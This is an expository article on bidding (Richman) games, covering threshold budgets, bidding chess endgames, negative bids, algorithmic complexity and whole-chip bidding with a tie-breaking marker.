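Suppose Blue has $60 and Red has $40. If Blue attacks, Red bids her whole $40. Blue must pay at least that much to win the auction, which leaves him with at most $20 against her $80, and he loses the next auction. An attack by Red fails in the same way, so both players bid nothing and pass forever. On the row r, far, near, b, a player had to pay the opponent to keep the token between the targets, but at this standoff players can stall without paying.

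If the game were symmetric, Blue could make Red's attacking move himself, taking the token to the position where Red has to win two auctions in a row. Red could likewise make Blue's attacking move. The threshold would then be the average of 1/4 and 3/4, which is 1/2, and the richer player would win.

Larsson and Wästlund note that the strategy most likely to win a random-turn game may differ from the one most likely to avoid losing. At the standoff, if Red always passes, Blue can win only by attacking, and he then wins with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses. If Blue always passes, he can win only if Red attacks, but he avoids losing with probability at least 3/4.

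### The wall of pawns

Bidding chess has positions like the standoff. From here on, Blue plays White and Red plays Black. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and may move their own king to a square where the opponent can capture it.

In a position from *Endgames in bidding chess*, each player has a king and eight pawns. The pawns form a wall across the middle of the board, and none of them can move or capture. The white king is on e1 and the black king on e8, so each player can move the king back and forth behind the wall. Larsson and Wästlund state that a player with more than 1/4 of the money need not lose, so the game is a draw whenever both players have more than 1/4. This covers at least half of all possible divisions of the money.

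They support this by examining one way White, played by Blue, might try to break through. Suppose Blue has $70 and Red has $30. Blue moves his king to d4, where it attacks the black pawn on e5 but black pawns can capture it. Red bids all her money. To save his king, Blue must win the auction and pay her at least $30, which leaves him with at most $40 and her with at least $60. If he then captures the pawn on e5, Red wins the next auction and captures his king with the pawn on d6. If he retreats instead, he has paid Red at least $30 and gained nothing.

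With only the two kings on the board, the richer player can force a win. The wall of pawns prevents this because, to get near the other king, a king must cross squares that enemy pawns attack.

Larsson and Wästlund found by computer that the two thresholds are equal in every chess position with only three pieces, but they have no theoretical explanation. Known conditions that guarantee equal thresholds, such as both players having the same moves, do not apply to chess.

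### When nobody wants to move

Partisan games can also contain zugzwang, where each player wants the other to move. In the simplest case, Blue's only move leads to r and Red's only move leads to b, so whoever moves loses. Under the ordinary rules, both players bid zero and a coin toss decides who must move. A player with $90 then has no better chance of winning than one with $10, so the position has no threshold.

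Develin and Payne solve this by letting the higher bidder choose who moves. If Blue has $90 and Red has $10, Blue can bid $11 and force Red to move.

Larsson and Wästlund instead allow negative bids. If a player in their open auction names a negative price, the player who doesn't move pays the one who does. Suppose Blue names −$11 and Red has only $10. Red can either take $11 from Blue and move, or pay Blue $11 to move. She doesn't have $11, so she must move. In the whole-chip version described in *Endgames in bidding chess*, a player with n chips can name any whole number from −n to n. A player with more chips than the opponent can therefore always secure the next move or force the opponent to make it.

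Both methods lead to the same thresholds when bids can be any real number. Let u be the position after Blue's best move and w the position after Red's best move, and suppose the player who moves receives x from the other. If Blue moves, he has B + x and needs more than R(u). If Red moves, he has B − x and needs more than R(w). Both conditions can hold only if

B > ½ (R(u) + R(w)),

which is the usual average. In zugzwang, R(u) is larger than R(w), and the critical payment is half the difference. In Develin and Payne's version, this is what a player bids to make the other move. In the version with negative bids, a player names the same amount with a minus sign.

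Develin and Payne cite *Combinatorial games under auction play* as expressing doubt that the theory extends to partisan games. They reply that the basic results and arguments "go through unchanged" under their rule, which lets the higher bidder force the opponent to move.

This is true of the averaging rule and the link with random-turn games, but not of the theorem that rules out draws. Develin and Payne state that theorem for finite games without excluding partisan ones. The standoff and the wall of pawns are both finite games that contradict it. Their rule doesn't prevent a draw in either case, because a player whose opponent makes them move can pass or move a king behind the wall. Kant and Larsson describe the range of draws in finite partisan games as similar to the one Lazarus and colleagues found in infinite symmetric games.

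### A knight that should stay where it is

In 2008 John Beasley speculated in the magazine *Variant Chess* that some positions in bidding chess might call for negative bids. *Endgames in bidding chess* gives an example with just a white king on a1, a white knight on d1 and a black king on d4. The upper and lower values are equal here, so we can use a single value for White.

| Position | Value for White | Money Blue needs out of $10,000 |
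|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 21073/32256, about 0.6533 | $3,466.95 |
| After White's best move, knight to c3 | 10489/16128, about 0.6504 | $3,496.40 |
| After Black's best move, king to c4 | 21/32, or 0.65625 | $3,437.50 |

Each player's best move worsens that player's own position. If White moves the king, it gets closer to the black king. The white knight on d1 is three knight moves from the black king's square. It can go to b2 or f2, which are four moves away, or to c3 or e3, where the black king can capture it. White's least harmful move is knight to c3, even though Black may capture it.

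Blue needs $29.45 more after his own move and $29.45 less after Red's, so $29.45 is the fair payment to whoever moves. Suppose Blue has $3,500, which is $33.05 more than he needs. If he moves and receives $29.45, he has $3,529.45 and needs $3,496.40. If he pays Red $29.45 to move, he has $3,470.55 and needs $3,437.50. In both cases he has $33.05 more than he needs. If he moved without being paid, he would have only $3.60 more than he needs.

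With the same arrangement of pieces on a 4×4 board, White wins the random-turn game with probability 31/48 (62/96), but if White wins every toss and plays optimally, the game never ends. White's best moves from the starting position lower the value to 61/96. If White wins the next toss, the best move is to go back, which restores the value to 62/96. White cannot attack the black king in the corner without first putting the knight where that king can capture it, so White keeps moving back and forth until Black has to move.

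With bidding at fair prices, Red pays Blue 1/96 of the money when Blue leaves the starting position, and Blue pays it back when he returns, so neither player gains or loses money by repeating the two moves. Larsson and Wästlund found no gap between the upper and lower values in any three-piece ending on boards smaller than the usual one, so there is still no range of budgets that gives a draw.

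## How are the values calculated, and how hard is it?

On a graph without cycles, we can use the averaging rule to calculate the thresholds one at a time, working backwards from the targets. This fails on a cycle, because each position's threshold depends indirectly on itself. We can instead start with rough numbers and apply the averaging rule repeatedly, or guess which successors the players would choose, which turns the rule into a set of linear equations.

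### Repeated averaging

We can also calculate the threshold using the bounds R(v, t) and R′(v, t) from the proof with deadlines. Each round of averaging raises t by 1 and can only bring the bounds closer together. The threshold always lies between them, so we know how large the error can be.

Repeated averaging may never reach the exact value. Each round only adds and halves, so after t rounds every number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. The numbers for far approach 2/3 but cannot equal it.

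Averaging can also be very slow. Suppose 20 positions form a line. A player can move the token one step forward or back to the start from any of the first 19 positions (at the start, moving back means staying there), and to b or r from the last. The threshold is 1/2 everywhere, but if coin tosses decide the moves, the token must take 19 forward steps in a row to reach the last position, so a game from the start lasts about a million moves on average. After 1,000 rounds of averaging, the upper and lower bounds at the start are still more than 0.999 apart. Each additional position roughly doubles the number of rounds needed.

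### Guessing the successors that matter

If we knew which successor u of each position v had the lowest value and which successor w had the highest, the averaging rule would give one linear equation for each position, R(v) = ½ (R(u) + R(w)). We can guess u and w for every position, solve the equations and check whether the guess was right.

For example, we can add a square called "side" to the row. Players can now also move from far to side, and from side to far or near. The successor of far with the highest threshold must be r, because no threshold is above 1, but the one with the lowest could be near or side.

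| Guess for the lowest successor of far | far | near | side | Is the guess right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes, near is lower than side |
| side | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | No, near is lower than side |

Both rows solve their equations, but only the first satisfies the averaging rule. On a finite symmetric graph, the rule has only one solution, so numbers that satisfy it at every position must be the thresholds.

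The number of possible guesses quickly becomes very large. A position with three successors allows three pairs, so 20 such positions allow 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations, and 50 allow about 7 × 10²³. Lazarus and colleagues call the method "conceptually simple (though computationally dreadful)".

Linear programming removes part of the guesswork. It finds the largest or smallest possible value of a sum when the numbers in it must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and it does so quickly even for long lists. Suppose we guess only Red's move w from each position v. Blue's thresholds against that plan are the largest numbers, none above 1 and with 0 at b, that satisfy

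R(v) ≤ ½ (R(u) + R(w))

for every successor u of v. One linear program finds them all. If Red can choose her moves too, the inequality has to hold for at least one w instead of a given one. A linear program requires all its conditions to hold and cannot express "at least one of these", so we would still have to try Red's possible plans.

### Why thresholds are rational

The equations also show that every threshold in a finite symmetric game is rational. The argument is a simpler form of the earlier one for finite partisan games. The equations from the correct guess and the inequalities that confirm it have rational coefficients and exactly one solution. We can find that solution using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it is rational.

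Repeated averaging can find a rational threshold exactly if we know that its denominator is at most D. Two different fractions with denominators of at most D are at least 1/D² apart, so we can stop averaging once the bounds are less than 1/D² apart, because only one such fraction is left between them.

### Easy graphs

When no position has more than two successors, we don't have to guess which successor has the lower value, because the average of the two is the same either way. We can therefore write down the linear equations and solve them. For the line of 20 positions, this gives 1/2 everywhere without a million rounds of averaging.

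Undirected graphs, on which players can make every move in both directions until the token reaches a target, are also easy. Avni and Henzinger credit the 1999 paper on auction play with an algorithm for them. We can calculate the thresholds one route at a time, starting with a shortest route from b to r, along which they rise in equal steps, as in 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 on the row. We then take the routes that connect two positions with known thresholds through positions without them, choose the one on which the threshold rises most per step, and fill it in the same way. If the row has a detour from near to far through two extra squares, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/3 in three steps, so the extra squares get 4/9 and 5/9. A dead end takes the threshold of the position where it begins.

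### NP, coNP and the general case

Computer scientists usually classify yes-or-no questions, such as whether the threshold at v is above 1/2. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that we can check in polynomial time.
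- coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof.

Both easy cases above are in P. The general question is in NP and coNP because a list of all the thresholds can serve as proof of either answer. We check that the list satisfies the averaging rule, then read off the number at v. Only the correct list passes, since the rule has only one solution, and the fractions are short enough to check quickly.

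The question is therefore unlikely to be NP-complete, unlike the threshold repair problem. If an NP-complete problem were also in coNP, NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

Nobody knows whether the general question is in P. Avni and Henzinger say it might be, but that Richman games might also be as hard as simple stochastic games in general, a wider class in which some positions belong to a player and others are decided by a coin toss. Asadi and colleagues point out that a quick way to rewrite every Richman game with two successors per position would show that the question is in P, because we could then find the values by solving linear equations. Their own translation gives every auction two successors, but it adds positions that belong to one player, so the resulting game no longer has an auction at every position.

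### Faster algorithms in 2026

For a long time, the best algorithms for simple stochastic games were far from polynomial. According to *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, by Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, a randomized algorithm took subexponential time, but every known deterministic algorithm took exponential time in the worst case.

This changed in October 2026, when *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* proved that an algorithm can solve simple stochastic games exactly in quasipolynomial time. The algorithm solves the more general problem of finding a list of numbers that a contraction leaves almost unchanged. A contraction is an operation that brings any two lists of numbers closer together, with distance measured here by the largest difference between matching entries. A round of averaging never increases this distance, and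 it becomes a contraction if the game has a small chance of stopping at each move.

A preprint that OpenAI dated 5 October gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for games in which the players care about their average reward over endless play. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the preprint among manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) states that the algorithm finds the positions whose value is at least zero, using at most about 2 to the power c(log L)² steps, where L is the input length and c is a constant.

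We can test a Richman threshold with a method that decides whether a game's expected long-run average payoff is at least zero. In the random-turn game, let the token stay at a target forever once it arrives, and give Blue ½ for every move spent at his target b and −½ for every other move. His long-run average is ½ if the token reaches b and −½ if it does not, so the expected average is at least zero exactly when he wins with probability at least ½, or equivalently when his threshold is at most ½. Repeating the test with other cut-offs narrows the threshold down until only one possible fraction remains.

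Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of L but much more slowly than 2 to the power L. For L = 1,024 and c = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, while L³ is about a billion and 2 to the power L has 309 digits. The new bound is a large theoretical improvement, but a program that meets it could still be slow.

Lu and colleagues' own algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of positions with a coin toss is fixed. This doesn't give a polynomial bound for ordinary Richman games, because every position except the targets has an auction and so becomes a coin toss. The algorithm is more useful for games with few auctions, in which most positions belong to one player. If the aim is to reach a target, an older bound that Lu and colleagues cite is lower. For k fair coin tosses and n positions, it is proportional to k2ᵏ(k log k + n), so with ten auctions the time grows only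 in proportion to the number of positions.

### Chess with three pieces

In *Endgames in bidding chess*, Larsson and Wästlund calculate exact values for every position with two kings and one other piece. Blue again plays White, and the value for White is 1 minus Blue's threshold.

A few of these values are easy to find by hand with coin tosses. Suppose White has a king on a1 and a rook on h1, and Black has a king on a8. Black's best plan is to walk down the a-file to a2, next to the white king, which takes six moves. When White wins a toss, the rook attacks the black king from the side, and if White also wins the next toss, it captures the king. Black therefore has a 3/4 probability of completing each step, by winning at least one of two tosses. When the kings meet, one more toss decides the game. Black wins with probability ½ × (3/4)⁶ = 729/8192, so Blue, playing White, needs more than about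 8.9% of the money.

For the rest, Larsson and Wästlund wrote a program that calculates the upper and lower bounds for deadlines of up to several thousand moves. The first 1,000 rounds take a few minutes, after which the bounds differ by less than 10⁻⁹¹ in every position.

This suggests that each position has a single value, but it does not give the value exactly. Larsson and Wästlund had no useful limit on the size of the denominators, so they could not say in advance how close the bounds needed to be. They instead took the fraction with the smallest denominator between each pair of bounds and tested whether all these fractions satisfied the averaging rule. On the row r, far, near, b, this method finds the thresholds after three rounds:

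| Rounds | Bounds for far | Simplest fraction | Bounds for near | Simplest fraction | Averaging rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| 3 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/3 | Yes |

In chess, the number of violated equations sometimes rose from one round to the next, but it reached zero at round 2,644. It had to stay at zero after that, because any solution lies between the bounds in every round, and the simplest fraction in an interval is also the simplest in any smaller interval inside it that still contains that fraction.

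| Piece besides the kings | Rounds until the fractions stopped changing | Largest denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 30 | 16 |
| Queen | 156 | 2²⁸, about 268 million |
| Rook | 331 | about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Knight | up to 2,644 | a number with 138 digits |

Some pawn positions also need many rounds, because the pawn may become a knight.

### Checking that play ends

In a symmetric game, the calculation would now be complete. But chess is partisan, and many different numbers satisfy the averaging rule at a position like the standoff. Larsson and Wästlund therefore had to prove separately that neither player could stall for ever.

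They consider the random-turn game and let White play only moves that are best according to the calculated values. This keeps Black's chance of winning from rising above 1 minus the value for White, but the game might never end. To rule that out, they label the positions:

1. A position in which a player has captured a king gets the label 0.
2. A position gets the label 1 if one of White's best moves leads to a position labelled 0, or if all of Black's moves do.
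3. Later labels follow in the same way from the ones before.

Among the best moves, White chooses one that leads to the lowest label. Then, from any position with a label above 0, the next move has at least an even chance of leading to a lower label. From label n, the game ends within n moves with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, so play cannot keep returning to labelled positions forever. If every position has a label, White wins with the calculated probability.

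The standoff fails this test. If we give it the threshold 0.6, passing is the only best move for Blue and is also possible for Red, so the standoff never gets a label.

In the chess endings, it was enough to check the positions where White's best move and Black's best move lead to equal values. From any other position, White's best move leads to a position with a higher value or, in zugzwang, all of Black's moves do. We can therefore label the remaining positions in order of value, starting with the highest.

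The program found four kinds of position to check: two bare kings, a bishop on squares of the opposite colour to the black king's, a pawn with the black king in front of it, and eight positions in which the white king is stuck near a corner in front of its own pawn. In all of them, each player can win with probability 1/2 by moving their king towards the other king, though Black should capture a blocked pawn first. Every position gets a label, and still does when the players' roles are exchanged, so the fractions from round 2,644 are the exact values.

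### A denominator with 138 digits

The largest denominator belongs to a position with a white king on a5, a white knight on h4 and a black king on a8. Its value for White is about 0.5894104617, so out of $10,000 Blue needs about $4,105.90. The numerator and denominator of the exact fraction each have 138 digits.

If best play always ended within a fixed number of coin tosses, the denominator of a position's value would be a power of 2, because each sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. Any other denominator means that some sequence of tosses keeps the game going for ever. The simplest example on a full-size board, with a white king on d1, a white rook on d5 and a black king on f6, has the value 249/320. The 138-digit denominator is 2¹³¹ times an odd number that has a 48-digit factor.

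Larsson and Wästlund take the size of this number as a sign that the pattern of best moves is very intricate. Even a small shift in position can change the best move. With a white king on c2, a white pawn on d7 and a black king on e6, White should turn the pawn into a knight, which is better than a queen by 1/4096 of the money, or $2.44 out of $10,000. If all three pieces are shifted one square to the right, the queen is better by 5/4096.

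A player with money to spare doesn't need such precision. With $4,200 in the knight ending, Blue can miss the critical bid by $94 and still be winning. If bids must be in whole chips, even the best move can depend on how many chips are in the game.

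## What changes when bids are whole chips?

People who play bidding games for fun usually bid with chips, so every bid is a whole number. Develin and Payne worked out the theory of this version. Ties happen often when there are only a few chips, though they hardly matter when money is finely divisible. With enough chips, most finite games behave almost as they do with divisible money, but with few, even a player who holds all of them may be unable to win a game that the richer player would otherwise win.

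### The tie-breaking marker

To settle ties without tossing a coin, Develin and Payne give one player a tie-breaking marker at the start. When the bids are equal, its holder either wins the auction and hands the marker to the opponent, or lets the opponent win and keeps it. The winner pays the bid as usual. (Under some other tie rules, neither player may have a winning strategy.)

An asterisk shows who has the marker, so 4* means four chips and the marker. If there are 8 chips in the game and Blue has 4*, Red has 4. If Blue has 4, Red has 4*. From worst to best, a player's possible holdings are

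0, 0*, 1, 1*, 2, 2*, …

This order rests on two facts, that the marker never hurts its holder and that it is worth less than a chip.

To prove the first, suppose Blue can win with *a* chips when Red has *b* chips and the marker. If Blue holds the marker instead, he follows the same plan. The first time the bids are equal, he uses the marker to win the auction and hands it to Red. The players are then where they would be if Red had held the marker from the start and let Blue win the tie. Blue's plan already covers that choice by Red, so he still wins.

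For the second, suppose Blue can win with a* against Red's b + 1 chips. He can also win after swapping the marker for one of Red's chips, which gives him a + 1 against b*. He follows his old plan, except that he bids x + 1 whenever he would have bid x and used the marker in a tie.

- If he wins the auction, he has a − x chips left and Red has the marker, just as if he had won with x and the marker.
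- If Red also bids x + 1 and wins with the marker, he has a + x + 2 chips and the marker. Under the old plan, he would have had one chip fewer after Red outbid him with x + 1.
- If Red bids more, he still has an extra chip in place of the marker, and he continues in the same way.

When the plan doesn't use the marker, he makes the same bid as before, and a similar argument works.

The chip in this swap has to come from Red, because a chip from outside the game may be worth much less than the marker. Suppose Red has no chips and Blue must make three moves in a row. With 3*, Blue wins the first move with the marker, the second with 1 chip and the third with 2. If Red starts with the marker, Blue must bid 1, 2 and 4 chips, so he needs 7.

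Develin and Payne also show that a player with the marker never needs to keep it by letting the opponent win a tie above zero. Instead of bidding 5 and letting Red win ties, Blue can bid 4 and use the marker to win ties. If Red bids 5 or more, the result is the same. If she bids less, he pays 4 chips and the marker instead of 5 chips, which is at least as good for him.

When both players bid zero, it can be right for the holder of the marker to keep it. Suppose both players have the same number of chips and whoever makes the second move wins. The holder should bid zero for the first move, let the opponent make it, and then bid all their chips and the marker for the second.

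### Rounding the average

When bids are whole chips, the threshold T(v) is the smallest number of chips with which Blue can force a win from v. If there are k chips in total, T(b) = 0 and T(r) = k + 1, which is more than anyone can have.

Let u and w again be the successors with the lowest and highest thresholds. Let p be the number of chips in T(u) and q the number in T(w), ignoring the marker in both. Develin and Payne prove a rounded version of the averaging rule:

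- If p + q is even and T(u) does not include the marker, T(v) is (p + q)/2.
- If p + q is odd and T(u) includes the marker, T(v) is (p + q + 1)/2.
- Otherwise, T(v) is (p + q)/2, rounded down if necessary, plus the marker.

The simplest example is the game in which whoever moves first wins. Here p is 0 and q is k + 1. With 8 chips, p + q is 9, which is odd, and T(u) does not include the marker, so the third case applies and the threshold is 4*. If each player has 4 chips, the one with the marker bids everything and wins. With 7 chips, p + q is 8 and the first case gives a threshold of 4, which is enough to outbid Red's 3*.

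The rule depends on whether T(u) includes the marker, but not on whether T(w) does. When Blue loses an auction, Red has either paid at least one chip more than Blue bid or handed Blue the marker. With the right bid, this leaves Blue with at least q chips and the marker, which is enough at w whether or not T(w) includes the marker. When Blue wins an auction by using the marker, he gives it up, so if he needs it at u, he must have an extra chip instead.

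All the cases appear in the game where Blue must win two auctions in a row, first at s and then at m:

| Chips in total | Blue needs at m | Blue needs at s | His bid at s | He then has at m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4* | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7* | 2 and the marker | 5 |
| 10 | 5* | 8* | 2 and the marker | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

With divisible money, any share above 3/4 would be enough for Blue to win two auctions in a row, but with 8 chips in total, even 6* (six chips and the tie-breaking marker) is too little. Red bids her 2 chips in the first auction. If Blue also bids 2 and uses the marker to win the tie, he has 4 chips left against her 4*. If he bids 3 to keep the marker, he has 3* against her 5. Red can win the second auction in either case.

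### Adding more chips

Blue's threshold at s rises by three chips for every four added to this game. He needs 7 chips out of 8, 10 out of 12 and 301 out of 400, so the share he needs approaches 3/4.

Develin and Payne prove that this happens whenever each position has finitely many successors. If Blue's share is above the continuous threshold by any fixed margin, he can force a win once there are enough chips. With divisible money, he could win within some number of moves t. With chips, he makes the same bids rounded up, which adds less than one chip per move. When the total supply is large enough, his margin is more than t chips, which covers the rounding.

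The exact repetition has a similar explanation. Choose a whole number M such that M times any threshold or critical bid is whole. In the two-move game, M is 4. Add M chips at position v, giving M·R(v) of them to Blue and the rest to Red. Blue adds M times the critical bid to each of his old bids. Whoever wins the auction, Blue has at least M·R(w) extra chips at the next position w, so his old plan still works.

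This argument requires Blue to choose moves that are best with divisible money. When chips are scarce, rounding can make a different move better. Develin and Payne show that in a finite game this stops once the total is large enough, so a finite table covers all possible numbers of chips. (Their proof assumes a single continuous threshold at each position, which some partisan games with cycles lack.)

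Periodic results can still look strange. In a game called Ultimatum, the player who makes the first move wins unless the opponent wins the next n auctions. If the opponent does, play returns to the start. For n = 2, when both players have the same number of chips, the one with the marker can force a win unless that number is one more than a multiple of 4 (1, 5, 9, 13 and so on), in which case the game is a draw.

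### Tug o' War

In Tug o' War, the token starts in the middle of a row, n steps from each end. Blue wins if it reaches the right end, and Red wins if it reaches the left end. The winner of each auction moves the token one step in either direction. With divisible money, the threshold in the middle is 1/2, so the player with more money wins.

When bids are whole chips, it is possible that neither player has enough to get to the end. Suppose n is 10, Blue has all 9 chips, and Red has only the marker. Red bids zero every time and uses the marker whenever she can. Blue can buy nine steps for a chip each, but that leaves him one step short with no chips. Red then uses the marker to move the token back, Blue uses it to move forward again, and they can repeat this forever, so Blue cannot win.

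Develin and Payne prove this by adding the token's position to the number of chips Blue has, counting the marker as a chip and the middle position as 0. This total never rises when Red plays this way, because Blue gives up at least a chip or the marker for each step to the right, and Blue receives the marker whenever Red uses it to move left. The total is at least n when the token reaches the right-hand end, so Blue cannot win if he starts with fewer than n chips, including the marker.

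If he has at least n by this count and Red has fewer than n actual chips, he can win. He bids 0 when he has the marker, using it if there is a tie, and bids 1 otherwise. The total never falls, so he can always afford the remaining steps at 1 chip each. To stop him, Red must eventually pay 2 chips, or 1 chip and the marker, for a move. This raises the total, and she cannot do it forever.

The results repeat when each player receives n more chips. For n = 10, we can therefore divide each player's chips into complete tens and a remainder. The player with more complete tens wins. If they have the same number of tens, the game is a draw unless the player with the marker has a remainder of 9. For example, a player with 40 chips beats one with 39*, but 49 against 40* is a draw. With 1,009 chips in total, neither player can force a win when Blue has from 500 to 509, apart from the marker exception.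 This range is less than 1% of the total.

Adding chips may never eliminate the draw if a position has infinitely many successors. In another of Develin and Payne's examples, the first mover chooses the length of a game of Tug o' War. The continuous threshold of the whole game is 1/2. Suppose Blue has 75 chips and Red has 25*. Red bids all 25. If Blue bids 26 to outbid her, he has 49 against her 51*, so he can no longer force a win. If he doesn't outbid her, she chooses a game so long that neither player has enough chips to reach the end. The same strategy works for Red when Blue has 750 chips and she has 250*, or with any larger numbers in this proportion.

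Develin and Payne leave open whether, in infinite games where each position has finitely many successors, the moves that are best with divisible money always become best once there are enough chips.

### Bidding tic-tac-toe

In tic-tac-toe, we can find out what Blue needs to force a win by counting a draw as a win for Red. With divisible money, the best first move for either player is the centre:

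| Position | Share Blue needs to force a win | Critical bid |
|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 133/256 | 41/256 |
| Blue has the centre | 23/64 | 1/8 |
| Red has the centre | 87/128 | 17/128 |

The threshold for the empty grid is the average of the other two. If there is $1,000 in the game, the first move is worth about $160. The second move is worth $125 if Blue has the centre and about $133 if Red does.

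Red also needs 133/256 of the total to force a win, so Blue can avoid losing with more than 123/256. The game is a draw if Blue's share is between about 48% and 52%, including when the players start with equal amounts.

If Blue takes the centre and wins the second auction, he should take a corner. If Red does, she should take a side square, because she only has to stop Blue from making a line.

With 200 chips in total, Blue needs 104 to force a win and bids 32 for the first move. If he has from 97 to 103*, the game is a draw. Every 256 chips added to the total raise the number he needs to win by 133.

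With 8 chips, his threshold is 4*, so the marker is enough to decide a game between players with four chips each. Develin and Payne describe such a game, in which the player we call Blue starts with the marker:

| Bids | Move | Blue then has | Blue then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | Blue uses the marker and takes the centre | 3 | 3 |
| 1 each | Red uses the marker and takes the top left | 4* | 4* |
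| 2 each | Blue keeps the marker and Red takes the top right | 6* | 6* |
| 2 each | Blue uses the marker and blocks at the top centre | 4 | 3* |
| 4 each | Red uses the marker and blocks at the bottom centre | 8* | 7 |
| 0 each | Blue uses the marker and takes the middle left | 8 | 4* |
| Blue 1, Red 0 | Blue takes the middle right and wins | | |

Develin and Payne's tables show that the loser could not have saved the game, even though both players started with four chips and ordinary tic-tac-toe tends to end in a draw. Blue started with exactly the 4* he needed and had enough after every move. When the players have equal numbers of chips, the marker is enough to force a win only if each has 1, 2, 4 or 5 chips. With any other number, the game is a draw.

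The centre is a best first move for Blue at every total except five chips. Suppose Blue has 3 of the five and Red has 2*. Blue bids 1 for the first move and, if he wins the bid, has 2 left. That is enough if he takes a corner, but he would need 2* if he took the centre. With divisible money, opening in a corner instead of the centre would raise his threshold from 133/256 to 137/256. Rounding to whole chips makes the corner as good as the centre at 16 totals, the largest of which is 26. With more than 26 chips, the corner is always worse.

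### More than one solution

We can calculate chip thresholds by repeated averaging, as with divisible money. But if positions can repeat, the rounded averaging rule may have more than one solution, even on a finite symmetric graph. *Computing Threshold Budgets in Discrete-Bidding Games* (Avni and Sadhukhan, 2022) describes this complication, which Develin and Payne did not discuss.

The row r, far, near, b has this problem when there are 3 chips:

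| | far | near |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 3 | 1* |
| Second solution | 2* | 1 |

The first solution gives what Blue needs to force a win, and the second gives what he needs to avoid losing. At far, the game is a draw if Blue has 2* and Red has 1. Blue bids 1 and uses the marker, which leaves him with 1 against Red's 2* at near. Red then wins the next auction in the same way, and the token returns to far with Blue holding 2* again. With no chips, the players take turns by passing the marker back and forth, and the row is a draw as in ordinary play. Kant and Larsson point out that alternating turns are the special case of chip bidding with zero chips.

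Avni and Sadhukhan count endless play as a loss for Blue and prove that his thresholds are then the largest solution of the rule. Repeated averaging finds this solution if we start from the highest possible numbers. Each position's number can only fall and has about 2k possible values, so the calculation takes at most a number of rounds proportional to k times the number of positions.

This is quick for 10 chips but not for a trillion. A trillion has only 13 digits, and each additional digit multiplies the bound by ten, so the time can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

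### Checking a proposed solution

Checking a list of thresholds against the averaging rule is enough when money is divisible. When bids are whole chips, a wrong list can also pass this check, so Avni and Sadhukhan add a second test.

The proposed thresholds determine Blue's bid at every position. Red sees this bid and either lets Blue win the auction or outbids him by the smallest possible amount. The players still choose their moves, so the result is an ordinary turn-based game. If Blue can win it from every position, the proposed thresholds are correct.

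Blue's bid depends only on the token's position and on whether he has the marker, since he can ignore any extra chips. This game therefore needs only three versions of each position, instead of one for every possible number of chips, which would make it far too large. In the three versions, Blue has exactly the proposed threshold, the next holding above it, or more. If he reaches the third, his surplus over what he needs has grown, and he starts the same plan again. This can happen only finitely many times because the number of chips is limited.

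On the row with 3 chips, the test rejects the second solution because Red can keep returning the token to far when Blue holds 2*. It accepts the first because Blue starts with all 3 chips and Red has only the marker. Blue bids 1 at far, then his remaining 2 at near, and Red can't match either bid.

A list of thresholds can therefore again prove whether a threshold exceeds a given number, so this question is in NP and coNP even when the number of chips is huge. The winning strategy needs memory proportional to the size of the graph, whereas earlier strategies could need exponentially more.

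### Chips in games that never end

Players may also have goals for a game that never ends. For example, Blue might want the token to visit a certain position infinitely often, while Red wants the visits to stop. Aghajohari, Avni and Henzinger (2019) prove in *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games* that under the marker rule, one player always has a winning strategy in such games.

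They also give an example in which the chip game doesn't approximate the continuous game, however many chips there are. To reach the position he wants, Blue must win two auctions in a row, and the token can always return to the start for another attempt. With divisible money, he wins with any positive budget by making his bids smaller and smaller. With chips, Red bids zero and uses the marker whenever she has it. Blue can use the marker to win at most one of the two auctions, so he spends at least one chip on each attempt. Even with a million chips, he can make at most a million attempts before he loses.

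Avni and Sadhukhan find the thresholds for this kind of goal by limiting the number of visits. They first calculate what Red needs to prevent all visits, then what she needs to allow at most one, at most two, and so on. These amounts never increase as the limit rises. When two successive limits give the same amounts at every position, those are her thresholds for making the visits stop. If she has less, Blue can force another visit and still leave her with less than she needs, and he can repeat this forever.

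The same idea works for parity goals, in which each position has a number and Blue wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. Avni and Sadhukhan prove that the thresholds for these goals also satisfy the rounded averaging rule and that the problem of calculating them is in both NP and coNP.

Parity games with ordinary turns are in both classes too, but nobody has proved that they are in P. Aghajohari and colleagues show that any such game can be turned into a bidding game with no chips. From each position, they add a move that loses for the player whose turn it was in the original game. The opponent would choose that move if given the chance, so the player with the marker has to use it. A polynomial algorithm for parity bidding games would therefore also solve ordinary parity games in polynomial time.

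Avni and Murra report that the problem is only known to be P-hard when the goal is just to reach a target, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in P. They show that it becomes much harder with more than two players. Deciding whether one group of players can beat the rest is then PSPACE-hard, even with few chips, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof uses single chips to represent the variables in a logical formula. When a player pays a chip that cannot be divided among the others, one of two players receives it, and which one does determines whether the variable is true or false.

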